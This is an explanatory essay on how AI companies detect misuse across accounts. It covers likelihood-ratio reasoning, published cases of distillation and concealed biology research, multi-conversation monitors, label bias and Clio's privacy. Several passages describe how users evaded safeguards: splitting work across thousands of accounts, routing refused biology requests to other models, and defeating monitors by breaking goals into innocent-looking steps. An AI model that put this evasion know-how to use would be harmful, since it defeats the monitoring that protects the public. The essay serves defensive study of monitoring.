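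Sometimes the facts that reveal misuse are outside the conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the fraud.

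### How signals combine

Take the made-up translation service again, but count accounts instead of requests. One account in 10,000 belongs to a threat actor, so the odds that any given account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among malicious accounts than among innocent ones. Suppose an account shows three independent signals with ratios of 20, 30 and 50. Its odds become

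(1 / 9,999) × 20 × 30 × 50 ≈ 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance that the account is malicious. By the earlier rule, if a wrongful ban costs $500, a ban is now worthwhile if it averts at least about $167 of harm. The strongest of the three signals alone would have given only a 0.5% chance that the account is malicious.

The polite email adds nothing to this calculation. If exporters and scam workers send such emails equally often, each email has a ratio of 1, and multiplying a thousand of those ratios still gives 1. The evidence has to come from how the requests relate to each other, or from something other than the text, such as a payment card that a banned account also used.

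Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group of users. In general, the second ratio has to be measured among accounts that already show the first signal, and the third among accounts that show both:

LR(A, B, C) = LR(A) × LR(B given A) × LR(C given A and B)

Suppose the three signals are writing in simplified Chinese, keeping mainland Chinese working hours and connecting through a VPN. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in China and keep Chinese hours. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so they also need a VPN to use it. Once the company knows the language, the hours might add a factor of only 3 and the VPN a factor of 2. The combined ratio would then be 120 instead of 30,000, and the chance that the account is malicious would be about 1.2%. A ban would be worthwhile only if it averted more than $41,000 of harm. A system that treated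 the signals as independent would still put the chance at 75%, including for many innocent people in China.

### Signals in the published cases

The most useful signals in the disruption reports connect accounts to each other or to something outside the service. OpenAI noticed that many of the specialised Korean-language accounts working on malware were active only in narrow periods of the day. In June 2026, OpenAI described a cluster of accounts that asked for cartoons about American tariffs that showed President Trump but left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. The cluster was connected to a network of likely fake social media accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions shared payment methods and synchronised traffic from many accounts.

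Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Where it appeared | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity only in narrow periods of the day | Korean-language malware accounts | An office's working hours |
| One kind of task per account | Korean-language malware accounts | Employees with specialised jobs |
| Registration email also reportedly used for phishing | Chinese-language hacking accounts | Somebody stole the mailbox |
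| Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic | A rival lab copying Claude | A company with many accounts |
| Links to likely fake social media accounts | The cluster that drew tariff cartoons | Somebody else reposted the material |

The last three signals are probably much stronger than the first two, because few innocent users share an email address with a phishing campaign, while millions work office hours. They are also less correlated with users' language and location. The companies presumably know of other signals that they don't publish, since publishing a signal helps people avoid triggering it.

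### A campaign made of ordinary requests

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another organisation does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

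In Anthropic's example prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, as any business user might. The campaign became visible when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic then traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

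By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven labs. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 each. Moonshot's traffic was much less conspicuous. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Many ordinary customers send more than that, so a limit on each account's volume would not have caught the campaign, and detecting it required connecting the accounts.

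Moonshot's customers had written those requests. They thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, but the company was passing their questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers, some of which it saved for training. Many of the requests therefore presumably really were innocent, although one came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who wanted surveillance footage of a particular person analysed. Training Claude to refuse these requests would teach it to refuse whatever Kimi's customers happened to ask about.

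Some distillation requests have a recognisable feature. Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise this kind of extraction. Claude also now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which makes its answers less useful for training a rival model and doesn't require refusing anyone. Bans have worked less well. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts first, so that it can act against all of them.

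Anthropic competes with these labs, and outsiders can't check its attributions. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory. Distillation is also unusually easy to detect by volume, because training a model takes a huge number of answers, far more than the number of translations a scam needs.

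### Biologists whose purpose nobody knew

The number of requests mattered little in the five biology cases in Anthropic's September report. In the first, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and evading immunity. Scientists can do such work to develop vaccines, but this project would have taken place at a military research institute.

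The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, so the content filtering had worked. Anthropic investigated anyway, because of the institute, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the platform's location, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform then began sending other companies' models the biology requests that Claude would refuse, while Claude helped edit the chikungunya group's research papers.

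In the second case, a researcher hid their location and identity while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weak ones, and Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the application focused on weakening a virus.

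The last two researchers were using Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes, they said. One of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which substances were involved. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries.

Anthropic does not assert that any of these people intended harm. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. The combination of sensitive research and concealment was enough for the company to cut the researchers off, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The researchers themselves may not have known the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of scientists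 thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Concealing a location is weak evidence of a dangerous purpose, because anyone who uses Claude from an unsupported country has to do it, whatever they study. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Hiding a toxin's identity from Claude while using it to help write the report is more suspicious, although scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work secret. The bans were therefore justified under Anthropic's location rules, but the evidence that the users were working on weapons is much weaker.

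As with refusals, weak evidence can still justify a ban when the possible harm is very serious. If a wrongful ban costs a scientist $5,000 and the chance of a weapons programme is 1 in 1,000, the ban is worthwhile if it would avert more than about $5 million of harm when there is such a programme. A pandemic would cost far more than that. But a ban that keeps somebody out for only a few days may prevent almost none of that harm.

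### Detectors that remember

Researchers have recently started to measure how much detection improves when a detector uses more than one conversation. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for each user's prompts judged together. With a smaller model they had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. All the versions produced many more false alarms when harmful users mixed in plenty of harmless questions.

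For another design, described in *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) had experts list the components that a given attack requires. For phishing, these might be a login form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model identifies which components Claude, ChatGPT or another assistant has produced in each session, and the system flags a user who has collected enough of them. Checking sessions one at a time found 44.6% of the attacks, while pooling them by user found 75.0%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was about 95% in both cases.

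The system keeps every component it records, so an attacker can't hide one by waiting. But it also keeps the login forms and email templates that a web developer requests, and these accumulate over the years. The harmless examples in the test came mainly from a general collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the test gives little evidence of how often the system would flag web developers.

Neither of these detectors can track a person who opens a new account for each task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor intended to solve this by grouping similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When enough weak suspicions build up in a group, a second model reads the most suspicious conversations together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8%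 of hacking campaigns, compared with 55% for one that judged each conversation separately. Both monitors refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

At that error rate, a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 147,000 of them. The advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share is probably far higher in real services than in the simulation. The three studies tested attacks such as hacking and weapons work. A scam worker who only translates messages would give these detectors much less evidence of misuse.

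### Training a detector on investigators' labels

Retrospective harm labels suit this task much better than refusal training because both the labels and the detector's verdicts describe users. The exporter and the scam worker may have sent the same email, but their accounts have different histories, so a detector can learn to distinguish them without learning to treat polite emails as suspicious. Developers can still make several kinds of mistakes.

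All of an actor's accounts should go into either the training data or the test data. Suppose investigators tie 50 accounts to one scam compound, and a developer trains a detector on 40 of them and tests it on the other 10. The detector might learn a phrase that the compound often uses, find all 10 accounts and then miss the next compound. The test should preferably use operations that investigators discovered after the period covered by the training data. It isn't always clear which accounts belong together. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a developer would have to group accounts by shared infrastructure as well as by actor.

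Labels should also record the reason for each ban. If Anthropic labelled all 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 as threat actors, the detector would probably become good at finding people in unsupported countries. The toxin researchers' accounts should be labelled for evading the location rules, and perhaps also for unresolved concern about biology, but not for weapons development.

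Another mistake is to treat every account that the company hasn't banned as innocent. Some belong to threat actors nobody has found. Let s be the share of malicious accounts that investigators have labelled. If they found these accounts at random, then for an account with features x,

P(labelled | x) = s · P(malicious | x)

If only 20% of malicious accounts carry a label (s = 0.2), an account with a 75% chance of being malicious has only a 15% chance of being labelled, so a detector trained to predict labels will score it far too low. Dividing the score by s would correct this if s were known and investigators found malicious accounts at random, but neither is true. It is safer to treat accounts without a label as unknown rather than benign, and to have people check a sample of them.

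Accounts that haven't been banned may still be malicious, so counting them as errors when testing a detector can understate its precision. Suppose a detector flags 50 accounts, of which the company has already banned 15. If the developer counts the other 35 as errors, measured precision is 30%. If reviewers check those 35 and find that 20 are malicious, precision is 70%.

Precision also depends on how rare threat actors are. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in reality but not in benchmarks. Isak and Dressman's test set was roughly balanced. If exactly half its cases were attacks, precision of 95% would mean that the system flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. In a service with a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, it would then flag 75 malicious accounts and about 36,000 innocent ones, so its precision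 would be 0.2%. A flag from this system has a likelihood ratio of about 21, so it is about as informative as the weakest of the three signals in the earlier example.

The flag can still be useful as a first step. Suppose the company then checks the flagged accounts for a second, independent signal, which appears in 60% of malicious accounts and 2% of innocent ones. About 45 malicious accounts and 714 innocent ones would have both the flag and the second signal. Only 6% of these 759 accounts are malicious, which is far too few for automatic bans, but a team of reviewers could read them all. The second step also misses 30 of the 75 malicious accounts flagged in the first.

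Reviewers should see some accounts that the detector did not flag, without knowing which ones. Otherwise they may get used to agreeing with it. Their findings will also become labels for the next detector. If all those labels come from accounts the current detector flagged, the next one will learn to find the same kinds of actors and keep missing the others.

### Harm during the wait

A detector that needs a history of requests has to let some harmful ones through first. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested whether and when monitors raised the alarm. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that might be innocent, and one at message 71 would come too late. The best monitors separated harmful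 transcripts from harmless ones well, but all of them timed the alarm poorly when an attacker had split the goal into innocent-looking steps.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how the harm develops. If a scam takes 500 translated messages and the detector needs 100 to recognise it, the company can still cut the scammer off before most victims have paid. Refusing on the text alone wouldn't be faster, since the first 100 messages look like everyone else's. But no one can recover stolen data or take back a dangerous answer about a virus, so requests that risk those harms need a content check before the model answers. Live monitoring also shortens the delay. The system that groups similar requests across accounts caught campaigns about 30% earlier than the ordinary monitor, and it did not noticeably slow about 99% of the traffic.

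### Actors who spread their work out

Some threat actors leave very little history in any one account. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to replace than a username. But families, offices and universities also share these, so an innocent student could come under suspicion because of someone else in the same building.

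No company sees what a user does on another company's service, so each sees only part of a project that uses several companies' models, as the chikungunya platform did. Publishing cases helps a little. OpenAI read Anthropic's account of an influence operation and recognised the people behind it from an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The companies could connect many more cases by pooling users' conversations, but that would expose innocent people's private messages to several firms instead of one. They already share technical indicators, which exposes much less private information but detects fewer cases than pooling conversations would.

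### Signals that stand in for nationality

The calculation about Chinese users shows how a detector can flag people for where they live. The labels make this more likely, because American companies look hard for operators from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and the accounts they find will share those countries' languages and working hours. Deleting the user's language from the data doesn't solve the problem, since working hours and VPN use carry much of the same information.

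An average error rate can also hide the problem. If 3% of innocent users write in one language, a detector could wrongly flag 2% of them and 0.04% of everyone else, and its overall error rate would still be only about 0.1%. Developers should report errors for each language separately. They can also require at least one signal connected to harm, such as a link to a phishing campaign, before a person reviews the account. This would miss some careful malicious users, but people would no longer be sent to review just for being foreign.

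### Watching everyone's conversations

A detector that looks for patterns across requests has to keep some record of what people did, whereas a classifier that checks one request can discard it afterwards. Nearly all of the people recorded are innocent. Clio is Anthropic's attempt to find patterns without having staff read everybody's conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, drops groups that come from too few accounts, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model then removes any description that still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

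In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. A company could use the same method to count how many people make a kind of request before deciding whether to train a model to refuse it.

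The privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse. Anthropic then keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff have access. Anthropic needs this access to ban anyone, but it means the people who can punish users also see the most about them. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone. They also warn that Clio can miss rare behaviour, including a single case of extreme misuse.

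Even the published summaries may reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they added conversations that made the summaries reveal the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters. In August 2026, it announced that outside testers had failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an outsider who plants conversations.

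This monitoring doesn't cover customers whose contracts forbid data storage. The chikungunya platform sent its traffic through a service with such terms. Anthropic now argues that providers can't offer their most capable biology models safely without keeping some data.
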